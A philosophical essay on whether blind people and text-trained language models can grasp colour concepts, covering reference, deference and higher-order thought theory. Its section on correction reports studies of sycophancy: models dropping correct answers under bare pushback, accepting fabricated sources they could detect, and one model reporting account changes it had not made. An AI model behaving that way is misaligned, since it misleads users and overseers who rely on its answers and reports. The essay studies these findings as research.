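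There is better evidence that blind people and GPT-4 find different things easy. Blind people often don't know the usual color of a thing but can explain why it might be colorful. GPT-4 readily gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, because it learned from vastly more text than anyone could read or remember. If speakers have to borrow arbitrary facts about color from others, GPT-4 has borrowed far more than any blind person. As Hauptman and colleagues say, it is an open question whether GPT-4 also has something like blind people's understanding of causes, since it could have produced human-like numbers by drawing on a huge store of descriptions. When they asked it to explain its estimate for the manual, it referred to the manuals "I've seen", which a sighted person might well say but a blind person probably wouldn't.

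Which authority a model relies on when it produces such sentences, if any, is a separate question. But the example shows why human-like answers about color are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a blind person, who has far less language to learn from.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. The rated features included how emotionally arousing a word is, how much people experience the thing it names by seeing or smelling it, and how much they use their hands or feet. Models agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons for features that do not concern a particular sense or part of the body. They did so in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses, all involving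 GPT-4, and 2 of 20 for movement.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reports vision ratings separately. Those from GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, correlated with people's at 0.27, and those from GPT-4 at 0.76. For the word "red", both models were close to people on how emotionally charged it is and how easy its meaning is to imagine, but differed from them on the senses and movement. GPT-3.5 did poorly on much the same question that Speed and colleagues' blind participants answered as sighted people do. The comparison is rough because the words and languages were different and GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Still, it suggests that blind people get more out of language than GPT-3.5 did, perhaps because they can connect what they hear with touch, sound and other people's behavior.

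Xu and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's advantage to training on images. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, also class it as a model trained on both text and images, but Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. They gave GPT-4 only words in their experiment, but if that version was also trained on images, the results don't show what a model can learn from words alone.

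The leading models now take images as well as text, so text-only models are of interest mainly for what they reveal about language. Images do not always help. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when the image-reading version of GPT-4 was shown the patches without codes, its ratings were no closer to the students' than those from the best text-only method. Giving it both patches and codes raised the average correlation to 0.80. In a fairer comparison between two small models of the same family and size, the one that took images reached 0.50 and the text-only one about 0.39. But *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* reports that models with vision did no better than comparable text-only ones on a test of sensory contrasts. The best score, 72 percent, came from BERT, an old text-only model.

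### Seeing red itself

These results don't show whether blind people know what it is like to see red. Blind people could give the same answers as sighted people about tomatoes, stop signs and the color circle whether they knew or not. Ball, Alter and Chalmers would all expect considerable agreement, so the studies can't be used to choose between their views. The results do count against Hume's claim that a blind man can form no notion of colors, unless a notion of colors has to include an image of them.

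A person with inverted color experience would also pass these tests of color similarity. She would say that red is closer to orange than to green, because the color of a tomato looks more like the color of an orange to her than the color of grass does. Her answers would be right, but they would not reveal which color experiences she was having. It is therefore hard to see how a blind person could learn which experiences sighted people have by mastering the same judgments.

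Brain imaging gets a little closer to showing what sighted people have beyond what language provides. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza worked on two relevant studies. In the first, led by Ella Striem-Amit, people born blind thought about things they could not perceive, such as a rainbow. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that their brains responded differently to these things than to either abstract ideas like freedom or things they could perceive, like rain. So color words do not seem to be just abstract vocabulary for them, although *Consensus Paper* calls color "only an abstract idea" for a blind person.

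The second study, by Xiaoying Wang and others in 2020, distinguished two forms of knowledge. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* summarizes evidence of this kind as showing that both blind and sighted people have knowledge of color from language, and that sighted people also have knowledge of it from the senses. Yousofipour could take this sensory knowledge to be part of a concept that blind people lack, while Ball could attribute it to sighted people's richer conception, and brain scans cannot settle which of them is right.

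Models that take images offer another way to test how well descriptions can substitute for seeing. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) used a standard test in which people put 15 colored caps in order of hue. People with normal vision arrange them in a smooth circle, while people with each of the three main kinds of color blindness make a distinctive pattern of mistakes because they confuse particular hues. Frontier models ordered the caps as a person with normal vision would. The researchers then told the models to answer as someone with a particular kind of color blindness and named the missing type of cone cell. For red-blindness, models scored only 2 and 7 out of 20, because they usually gave the order typical of green-blindness. When the researchers dropped the instruction and instead changed the colors in the images to match what color-blind people see, models got between 54 and 59 out of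 60 right across the three kinds.

The models may have reasoned badly from the description they had, so their failure doesn't show that no description can convey how things look to another person. A vision scientist, or Mary in her black-and-white room, could calculate the red-blind order from what she knows about cone cells, without having seen the caps as a red-blind person does.

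## Whether a text-trained model can defer to a linguistic community

A man blind from birth plainly belongs to a linguistic community. He learned the word "red" from people who were talking to him, he uses it to ask them questions, and he changes his mind when they tell him limes are green. A language model learned the word from text that people wrote for one another. It can also hold a conversation, and it often retracts a claim when a user objects. It is less clear whether this makes it a member of the community.

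The question is difficult partly because people use it to ask several things at once. They may want to know whether the model's word "red" refers to anything, whether the model has concepts, or whether it defers to people who know better, and the answers can differ. The word "red" on a printed sign refers to a color, although the sign has no concepts and defers to nobody. A dog may have concepts, but it does not defer to anyone about what words mean.

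### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke knows about Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read, but his use of the name still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

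A common objection is that a model receives only strings of symbols, which don't reveal what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings also have histories, and that a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the speaker doesn't know that history. Luke couldn't trace the history of "Peano", for example. If a model learned the name from the same sentence he did, its word could refer to Peano without the model having had any dealings with him. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community in a way that connects its words to their histories.

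Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a text-trained model can defer to a linguistic community, but they find the obvious reasons for saying no unconvincing. A speaker may need to draw the usual inferences, for example that an elm is a tree, but a model is well placed to learn such connections between words. A speaker may also need to intend to use words as the community does. This intention can't be explicit, since small children refer to things without ever thinking about reference. It would have to be what Mandelkern and Linzen call "lightweight", and they warn against demanding more of models than of children.

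They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. If he learned to use it competently, most people would say that he had joined the speech community and could refer to Peano. Izzy has even less sensory contact with the world than a blind man, so a model's lack of senses doesn't seem to exclude it from the community. But one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and readers naturally assume that he means it. They might judge the case differently if they thought the sender didn't want anything.

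Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to do without intentions altogether. Kripke said that someone who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it with the same reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, so they cannot meet it either. But he thinks the intention matters only because it ensures continuity between other people's use of the name and the new speaker's. Developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts, so a model's design ensures the same continuity. After that, a speaker needs no new intention each time she uses the name, as long as she does not decide to use it differently, and a model cannot make such a decision.

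Koch extends the argument about names to "paradigm terms", which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. "Water" is one example, and "red" may be another, since Putnam treated the two words alike in this respect. "Seeing red" could work similarly if it applies to the kind of state that ripe tomatoes typically cause in people with normal sight. In that case, a text-only model and a blind man who both produce "Ripe tomatoes make people see red" would be referring to the same experience.

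### Doubts about inherited reference

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training does not connect a model to its texts in the way Koch needs. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books uses Kant's sentences as data, and what Kant meant makes no difference to the count. On this view, training likewise uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. A model's sentences can still be true or false, but only because its designers meant it to give true answers, just as a thermostat's display can be correct about the temperature. The comparison with counting seems too simple, because the essay also grants that a model implicitly acquires a semantics and a conception of the world from this data. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own answers as evidence of how ChatGPT works.

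In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history cannot explain its reference. His argument relies on the idea that an explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John had untreated syphilis and José did not, that may explain why John has paresis and José does not, but it would not explain why John has paresis and another man with untreated syphilis does not.

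History explains why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in how people on Earth came to use the word, but it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, which was present whenever H2O was. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could explain this. But chemists also use the word for impure samples, for example when they ask for a drink, and even in research what they count as water varies with the experiment. An appeal to deference would therefore have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to only the right uses.

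"Seeing red" raises the same problem. Whenever people have seen red, they have also seen a color and had activity in the visual parts of their brains, so the phrase's history includes all of these, and something else must make it refer to the experience of red. But this is just as true when a blind man uses the phrase. Presumably the intentions or habits of sighted speakers pick out the experience, and he can borrow the phrase without picking out the experience himself. Ostertag does not show that a model could not do the same. He accepts that models' outputs could in principle refer if models can have the relevant intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

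Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are more firmly opposed. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." What she said is false because she intended "bat" to mean the animal, even though everyone else would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat.

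Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deference cannot replace intentions, because a person has to intend to defer. They reject "weak deference", the view that a speaker's word has its usual meaning as long as she picked it up by interacting with a community that uses it that way. When a woman reads about Peano on a website, she acquires a concept of him, and this concept explains how she uses his name afterwards. She defers even if she could not describe any of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing comparable happens in a text-trained model. It breaks text into fragments called tokens, many of which are not words, and learns which tokens are likely to follow which. Nothing in it represents the tokens as coming from a language rather than from, say, sequences of amino acids.

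The claim that a model represents "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket is true only when the word first enters the model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the model then repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that these adjusted representations form separate groups for the different senses of an ambiguous word.

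Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts could end up exactly like one trained on ours, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to whether their words are intelligible. This need not trouble a social externalist, since Burge's patient is also exactly alike in two communities and has thoughts in both. Their point about deference is harder to answer, because merely picking up a word does seem to fall short of deferring to anyone.

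### Meaningful words without thoughts

Grindrod doubts that a model trained only to predict text has states that represent the world the way thoughts do, because such a model would also learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing. But he thinks words can be meaningful without a thought behind each use, because speakers draw on a language that already exists.

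To show how, Grindrod adapts a distinction from the British philosopher Gareth Evans. The producers of a naming practice deal directly with the thing named and can add information about it, while consumers rely on information from others when they use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement and counts models as consumers. He gets a similar result from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that people keep reproducing a word because doing so serves speakers and hearers. On her view, the word's meaning depends on that history and not on the state of mind of whoever produces it.

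Evans's distinction between producers and consumers suits color words well. A blind man is a consumer of "red" and "seeing red", but a producer of his friends' names and of words for textures and sounds. A text-only model is a consumer of every word it uses. Its word "red" can still be about red, as long as the practice has enough producers. *Technohybridism* (2026) considers how a community's usage changes when models' outputs become part of it. If later models learned mainly from the outputs of earlier ones, their use of "red" could drift without anyone having looked at anything red.

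If Grindrod is right, a model could produce meaningful sentences about seeing red without having the concept of seeing red. Koch's argument doesn't show that models have concepts either, since he assumes they have no mental states. To have concepts, a model would need something that works like a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) describes a test for this in which researchers change one of a model's apparent beliefs and check whether the beliefs that follow from it also change while unrelated ones stay the same. A blind man who learns that limes are green, for example, will stop expecting them to match tomatoes but will not change his mind about the color of the sky.

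### What deferring requires

Burge's patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, whereas Marge, who said "faucets" when she meant "facets", would change only her word. This suggests looking for deference in how someone responds to correction. Someone who defers concludes that he was wrong about the subject, not that he and the other person use a word differently.

The patient also has a reason to accept the doctor's correction, since the doctor knows what arthritis is or how people use the word. He would not give up his belief just because another patient shouted at him. Most people with mistaken ideas about elms are never corrected, so deference must be a disposition to accept certain corrections. A single conversation is weak evidence of that disposition.

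In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), the researcher told several models that they had answered the same questions inconsistently in different languages. Gemini sometimes denied the inconsistency, which is similar to saying that the patient and the doctor were both right. Copilot did not defend the difference this way.

### Correction in training and in conversation

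Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to bring its outputs closer to existing text or to answers people prefer. If the texts usually call a certain shade orange, a model that would have called it red comes to call it orange. In an ordinary conversation those numbers stay the same, and a user's correction is more text for the model to process before it replies.

Training makes a model's use of words depend on the community's use, which is what Koch's account of reference requires, but this does not look much like deference. If a surgeon altered the patient's brain so that he stopped saying he had arthritis in his thigh, we would not say that he had deferred to the surgeon. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) similarly questions why a little more training on examples should correspond to any way of revising beliefs the model has already learned. Training also tends to reproduce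 whatever people write most often, even when anyone who had seen the things would disagree, as with green bananas.

Small children may learn many of their first words by something like conditioning, which is not very different from how a model is trained. But children later ask what words mean and accept the answers. Training could give a model a similar disposition, since people in the training texts often correct one another. One would look for this disposition in the model's conversations.

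Koch notes that developers of most current models do not add users' messages to the training data, so a chatbot doesn't carry what it learns in one chat into the next. A model that agrees in one chat that a shade is orange may call it red in another. This doesn't show that it failed to defer, since a man with severe amnesia could sincerely accept his doctor's correction and need to hear it again the next day.

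### Deferring and giving way

A more serious worry is that a model that says it was wrong may simply be giving way to whoever is speaking. Researchers call this sycophancy and attribute it partly to training on human preferences. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ten models abandoned correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?" That question contains no information about the subject, so the models had no expert judgment to defer to.

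Counting abandoned answers cannot distinguish a model that resists every challenge from one that resists only bad ones. Basta and colleagues therefore tested seven models both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, whether correctly or incorrectly, and had a simulated user push for a different answer. They used the same kinds of pressure in both cases and scored how well each model told the cases apart with a formula from signal detection theory:

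d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of cases in which the model defers to users who are right, and F is the same proportion for users who are wrong. The function z converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A model that defers 90 percent of the time in both cases scores 0. One that defers 90 percent of the time to users who are right and 10 percent to users who are wrong scores about 2.6.

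Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well. When the user cited a source that the models could not check, five of the seven changed their answers more readily, and four became worse at discriminating. Stronger wording made little difference, although *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges made a model more likely to agree. Instructing models to change their answers only on verifiable evidence mainly affected how readily they changed them, and it improved discrimination in only one model.

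For most of these models, then, accepting a correction shows little more than a readiness to agree. But a high score would not establish deference either, because a model could get one by checking its answer and working out who was right. Basta and colleagues would approve of such checking, since they think a claim of expertise should carry no weight if the model cannot verify it. Burge's patient, however, could not have discovered what arthritis is by thinking harder. He relied on his doctor and would have believed her even if she had lied. So a model that accepts a wrong answer from an apparently good source may be deferring, while one that works out the right answer for itself is not.

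Varying who offers the correction is therefore more informative. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models wrong answers to trivia questions and credited the same answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of the models, one note from the verified source reversed 45 to 88 percent of the previously correct answers. Most models followed the source more often than the user.

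Kumar and Chopra also found that agreeing with a wrong source and agreeing with a wrong user depend on partly different processes inside some models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied each kind of agreement and then removed it. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with the wrong source by about 70 percentage points and with the wrong user by about 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with the source by about 11 points and with the user by about 42. In two other models, each removal also had a larger effect on its own kind of agreement. Reliance on sources in these models is evidently not just a tendency to please the user.

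*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models' answers shift in proportion to the stated expertise of the person endorsing an answer, whether or not the answer is right. This is closer to what the patient does, but the models may be responding to little more than words like "expert" and "verified". A patient who notices that his doctor is making things up will stop relying on her, but *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models, when combining several sources, accepted fabricated statistics that they could reliably detect in isolation. Sometimes a model pointed out the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway.

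### A shade between red and orange

Suppose a user gives a text-only model the hex code of a reddish shade and asks what color it is. The model answers red. The user says it is orange, and the model replies that the user is right and it made a mistake. The patient might have said much the same to his doctor. But a model that accepts every correction would also say this, and so would one that had rechecked the code and noticed how much green light it specifies.

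To find out which of these is happening, a researcher could start many separate conversations and change only the grounds for the correction. Since people with normal sight have the best claim to know what color a surface is, the user could report that 90 out of 100 such people called the shade orange in daylight. In other conversations the 90 people would be color-blind, or the user would cite nobody and simply insist. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the disagreement stays the same and only the expert label varies. The three explanations predict different results:

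| What the user does | A model that defers | A model that gives way | A model that only rechecks the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what people with normal sight call the shade | Changes its answer | Changes its answer | Changes its answer only if the code supports this |
| Reports what color-blind people call it | Usually keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Changes its answer only if the code supports this |
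| Insists without giving a reason | Usually keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Changes its answer only if the code supports this |
| Admits to having made up the report about people with normal sight | Goes back to its first answer or becomes less sure | Says whatever the user now seems to want | Is unaffected |

The researcher should let the model reason before it replies, because this can change the result. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even an uninformative challenge helps models correct themselves if they can reason first, but *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made correct answers wrong without fixing wrong ones. The last row of the table also needs a control in which the user takes back the report but another good reason for calling the shade orange remains. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that models tend to change an answer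 when support for it disappears, even if the answer is still justified.

A model that defers should not accept every report about usage. If a user claimed that most people apply the word "red" to the code for pure blue, the model should treat the claim as doubtful, because it has learned from a vast amount of text how people use the word. The patient would likewise have doubted a doctor who told him that arthritis is a kind of bird.

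The researcher would also have to ask the model whether its first answer was true. If the model defers as the patient does, it should say that it called the shade red and that this was false. If it instead says the shade was red in its own sense of the word, it is treating the correction as a point about language. The shade must not be too close to the border, or a sensible person might accept both answers. It is better to ask directly than to judge from the tone of a reply. In a study with 300 participants, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that people may take a model's disagreement as neutral or even as agreement.

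Finally, the correction should affect the model's other statements and actions. If it had inferred that someone looking at the shade would see red, it should withdraw that inference without a reminder. If it is filling an order for red paint, it should leave the shade out. A model's statements do not always predict its actions. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers, and another model reported changes it had not made.

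A model would show deference if it regularly accepted corrections from people in a position to know, resisted the same corrections from others, called its earlier statement false, and revised the conclusions it had drawn from it. None of the sycophancy studies described here tested this whole pattern, and they mostly used questions of fact, not questions about what a word applies to. The GPT-6 models seem to be the best candidates, but their good scores could come from rechecking their answers rather than from deferring.

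A model that passed would show much the same behavior that led Burge to credit his patient with the concept of arthritis. This behavior would also be some evidence of the lightweight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen were unsure about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people's intentions can be implicit and show in their behavior, but they would probably say that the model was only predicting what a person who defers would write. That is hard to rule out from behavior alone. Blind people also learn from others how to take a correction, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs that can be corrected.

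## What higher-order thought theory asks of the concept of seeing red

Having the concept of seeing red lets a person wonder whether a baby sees red, or agree that tomatoes make people see red. According to higher-order thought theory, which the American philosopher David Rosenthal has developed since the 1980s, a person looking at a tomato consciously sees red only if she has a thought that she is seeing red. That thought must contain some concept of seeing red, and the concept also helps determine what seeing the tomato is like for her.

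### Being aware of seeing

According to Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, theories of this kind aim to explain how conscious mental states differ from nonconscious ones. They assume that people can see things without consciously seeing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives two standard examples. A driver deep in conversation may suddenly realize that she wasn't aware of the last few miles, yet she must have seen the road or she would have crashed. People with blindsight, who have damage to part of the visual cortex, seem to be blind in one region of their visual field. But when researchers ask them to guess whether an X or an O is there, their guesses are remarkably accurate.

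*Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) begins with the commonsense idea, called the transitivity principle, that conscious states are the ones we are aware of being in. The principle leaves open what kind of awareness this is. John Locke, and later David Armstrong, thought that people perceive their own experiences with a kind of inner sense. Rosenthal thinks the awareness is an ordinary thought, such as "I see red". An inner sense could detect an experience of red in someone who had no concept of it, but a thought consists of concepts, so on Rosenthal's theory a person needs suitable concepts to see anything consciously.

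People don't constantly notice themselves thinking "I see red" because, according to Rosenthal, higher-order thoughts are usually not conscious. If they had to be conscious, each would need another thought about it, and the series would never end. A person becomes aware of her higher-order thought only when she introspects, and then she has a further thought about it.

### Seeing red and seeing crimson

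On this theory, what a state is like for someone depends on how her thought describes it. In *Rosenthal’s Representationalism*, Berger and Brown contrast the thoughts "I see red" and "I see crimson". Suppose two people look at a crimson scarf and their eyes and visual systems respond to it in exactly the same way. One thinks that she sees crimson, while the other thinks only that he sees red. She is aware of seeing a particular shade and he is aware only of seeing some shade of red, so what seeing the scarf is like differs between them.

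Rosenthal supports this with examples of people who learn new concepts. A wine may taste different to someone who has taken a course in wine tasting, and someone who has studied classical music may hear oboes and clarinets as distinct for the first time. He takes this to show that the concepts people apply to their experiences change what the experiences are like. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "oaky" describes the wine, not the experience of tasting it. Learning the word may simply have changed how the person perceives wine.

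The same doubt applies to the scarf, because "crimson" is primarily a word for the color of things. Two people can also differ in what they see before they have any thoughts about it. Lee (2021) notes in *Modeling Mental Qualities* that an object may look crimson to someone who looks straight at it, but only red, with no particular shade, from the corner of her eye. He attributes the difference to the precision of the visual experience.

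Rosenthal therefore needs cases in which vision registers more than the person is aware of seeing. *Qualities and Consciousness* (Rosenthal 2023) describes an experiment by Diana Raffman in which participants compared neighboring patches of color. Some neighbors were identical, and others differed by a rise in wavelength too small for anyone to notice. Whenever a participant judged two patches the same, a disk appeared and she adjusted its color to match them. The settings roughly followed the rising wavelengths, although participants had judged the patches in each pair to be the same.

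So vision can pick up differences that do not affect how colors seem to the person. This would be expected if a fairly coarse thought determined how colors seem. But a coarse inner sense would produce the same result, so the experiment does not show that concepts are responsible.

### Which thoughts make a state conscious

Not every thought about seeing red will do. Raymont (2005), in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States*, quotes Rosenthal's requirement that the thought be "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric", and Lane and Liang describe similar conditions. In plainer terms:

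- The thought must assert that the person is in the state. Someone who doubts that she sees red, or wonders whether she does, is not yet aware of seeing it.
- It must be about the person herself. If she thinks that her brother sees red, this does not make her own perception conscious, or his.
- It must be about the present, and she must actually be having it. Thinking that she saw red yesterday is not enough, and neither is being ready to think that she sees it now. Peter Carruthers, who defends a rival version of the theory, disagrees about the last point. He holds that a perception is conscious if it is available to such thoughts, whether or not any occurs.
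- It must not seem to her to rest on an inference. A patient may conclude from what his psychoanalyst says that he wants to kill his boss, but the desire does not become conscious just because he believes this. Rosenthal rules out only conscious inferences. If a man unconsciously notices the spring in his step and infers that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness is conscious.

None of these conditions concerns how a person acquired the concepts in the thought. A man blind from birth may think that his friend sees red, or that he himself never has, and he may wonder what it is like. These thoughts fail the conditions, but not because he learned "seeing red" from other people. He could come closer if a neurologist persuaded him that his brain was in the state that goes with seeing red. He would then believe that he himself was now seeing red. But he would know that he had inferred this from what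 the neurologist said, so even if he was in that state, the belief would not make it conscious.

### From shades of paint to mental red

Rosenthal has a separate theory about the states that these thoughts describe. A visual perception of a red tomato has a property he calls mental red, rather than the redness of the tomato itself. According to Berger and Rosenthal, in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, mental red is the property of visual states that lets people tell red things from things of other colors. Such properties are mental qualities.

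In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) shows how one could in principle identify all of a person's mental qualities by testing what she can tell apart. Two shades are just noticeably different if she can distinguish them but could not if they were physically any closer. Her answers vary from trial to trial, so experimenters count two shades as distinguishable if she says they differ on a fixed share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more.

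A few shades are enough to show how the method works. We start with a red paint, A, and add yellow until a viewer can just tell the result, B, from A. We then add more yellow until she can just tell the new result, C, from B. B belongs between A and C on a map of the shades. A is more similar to B than to C, because B is one noticeable step away from A and C is two.

If we add white to B until she can just tell the new shade, D, from B, then D belongs next to B on the map. But she can also distinguish D from A and from C, so it has no place on the line through A, B and C, and the map needs a second dimension. A map of all the colors needs three dimensions, for hue, saturation and brightness. It ends wherever a further physical change would produce something she can't see at all. Rosenthal calls a map like this a quality space.

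The viewer could not tell paint A from paint B if both produced the same mental quality in her, so she must have a different mental quality for each shade. Rosenthal concludes that these qualities form a space that matches the space of shades. If a, b, c and d are her qualities for paints A, B, C and D, then b lies between a and c, with d off to one side. Quality b is whatever property of her visual states enables her to tell B from A, C and D. Mental red in the ordinary, broad sense covers a region of this space with many such qualities.

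Rosenthal admits that mapping colors this way would take too long to do in practice. Researchers instead ask people which of two samples is more like a third, then use multidimensional scaling to find an arrangement that fits the answers. Rosenthal prefers to base the theory on noticeable steps because it is often unclear what a judgment of similarity means. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to say whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Counting steps also works with animals, since researchers can train them to respond differently to two shades.

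This procedure does not depend on what seeing a color is like. Rosenthal thinks that mental qualities also occur in perceptions that are not conscious. He cites a 2014 study by Liam Norman and colleagues, in which a stimulus that people did not consciously see affected their responses to a visible one if the two had the same surface color. An infant or an animal could therefore have mental red without any concept of it. On Rosenthal's theory, the concept is needed only to be aware of the quality.

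Berger and Rosenthal also see no serious reason to think that someone could have inverted color experience and never find out. If mental red is whatever enables someone to pick out red things by sight, the supposedly inverted person has mental red when she looks at a tomato, as everyone else does. Philosophers who take inversion seriously, such as Chalmers, can reply that this settles only what to call her experience, not how it feels. But if Rosenthal is right, someone who knows which things a quality lets people pick out, and which other qualities lie next to it, already knows which quality it is, so a blind person could know which quality mental red is.

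### Describing a color experience to someone who has never had it

Rosenthal says it is straightforward to describe a mental quality to someone who has never had it if we compare it with other qualities. He thinks a quality seems impossible to describe only if we try to describe it by itself. Ned Block disagrees with him. Louis Armstrong is supposed to have said, when asked to explain jazz, that people who have to ask will never know, and Block thought this was about the best answer anyone could give to the question of what mental qualities are.

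This is convincing if the person lacks a single shade. Someone who has seen shades A, C and D but never B can learn that B is slightly yellower than A and slightly deeper than D, and she will have a good idea of what B looks like. Even Hume allowed that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing one.

Mary has less experience to draw on. She knows from the grays in her room how visual qualities can differ in brightness, but any description of where red lies among the colors will mention other hues, which she has not seen either.

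A man blind from birth has never had any color qualities, and Rosenthal's method suggests that his other senses cannot make up for the lack. Two stimuli are just noticeably different only if making them physically more similar would make them indistinguishable. This never happens with a color and a sound or a texture, because people can always tell them apart. Rosenthal uses this fact to distinguish the senses. It also means that no series of small steps leads from anything the blind man has felt or heard to red.

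A blind person can still learn how colors relate to one another, as many do in outline. In Rosenthal's terms, he can correctly describe mental red as the quality whose place among mental qualities matches red's place among colors. If he learned enough detail, his description might be better than most sighted people could give.

It is less clear that he would then know what it is like to see red. Rosenthal thinks that people can describe what an experience is like only by mentioning things they might perceive. For example, someone might say that what she sees is closer to the yellow of a lemon than to that of a canary. This usually works, but her listener has normally seen lemons and can draw on that experience. The blind man knows what color lemons are and which colors are similar to it, but he has no experience of yellow to draw on.

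Rosenthal would probably say that people feel something is still missing because they assume that each quality has a nature apart from its relations to others. He also complains that philosophers who think Mary learns something rarely say what it is. Yet his theory implies a difference between the blind man and his sighted friend, however good the blind man's description is. Understanding a description of a state is different from being aware of oneself as being in it. The friend often thinks that she is seeing red, without seeming to infer it, and the blind man does not.

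### Where the concept in the thought comes from

Defenders of phenomenal concepts say that a person must experience red first and gets the concept from that experience. Rosenthal can't say this about conscious experience. On his theory, a perception of red is not conscious as a perception of red until the person has a thought containing a concept of that kind, so she must already have the concept.

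In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) considers how people come to have concepts of their own mental states, mainly thoughts. He argues that being conscious of our own thoughts already uses these concepts and so cannot explain how we got them, though many philosophers would say it is how we find out what thoughts are. His alternative explanation comes from a story that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956.

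Sellars imagined a people who talk and understand one another but have no idea that anyone has thoughts. They know what a remark means from how it connects with other remarks, with what people do and with what is happening around them. Then a genius called Jones wonders why people say what they say. He suggests that when someone says "It's raining", a state inside her caused her to say it, and he describes the state in the words she used. Jones arrives at the concept of a thought that it is raining without having noticed any thoughts of his own.

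At first people can apply his theory to themselves only by observing what they say and do. Later they learn to report their thoughts directly. Rosenthal compares this to the history of genes, which scientists first posited to explain heredity and later saw under a microscope. Sellars did not explain why people would learn to report their thoughts directly, so Rosenthal offers a reason. Whenever it is appropriate to say "It's raining", it is also appropriate to say "I think it's raining". After enough practice, anyone ready to say the first is ready to say the second. She then has the thought that she thinks it is raining, and it does not seem to her that she inferred it. This higher-order thought makes her thought about the rain conscious.

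Sellars believed that something like this happened gradually among early humans. Rosenthal adds that children today may acquire the concept of a thought through a simple form of Jones's reasoning and what adults say to them. He does not discuss deference, and his account doesn't require it. But on his account, people can teach the concept of a thought, since it starts as a way of explaining what others say and do. If the concept of seeing red were similar, a blind child could learn it as other children do.

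Seeing red is a perception rather than a thought, however, and Rosenthal gives a different account of perceptions and bodily sensations. He argues that every creature has to work out which sights go with which sounds and feelings. An animal that hears a growl and sees a shape in the grass needs to register that both come from the same thing. Rosenthal says it can do this only by having thoughts about which of its sensory inputs occur together. These thoughts are about its own perceptions, so they make the perceptions conscious very early, before the creature has any language.

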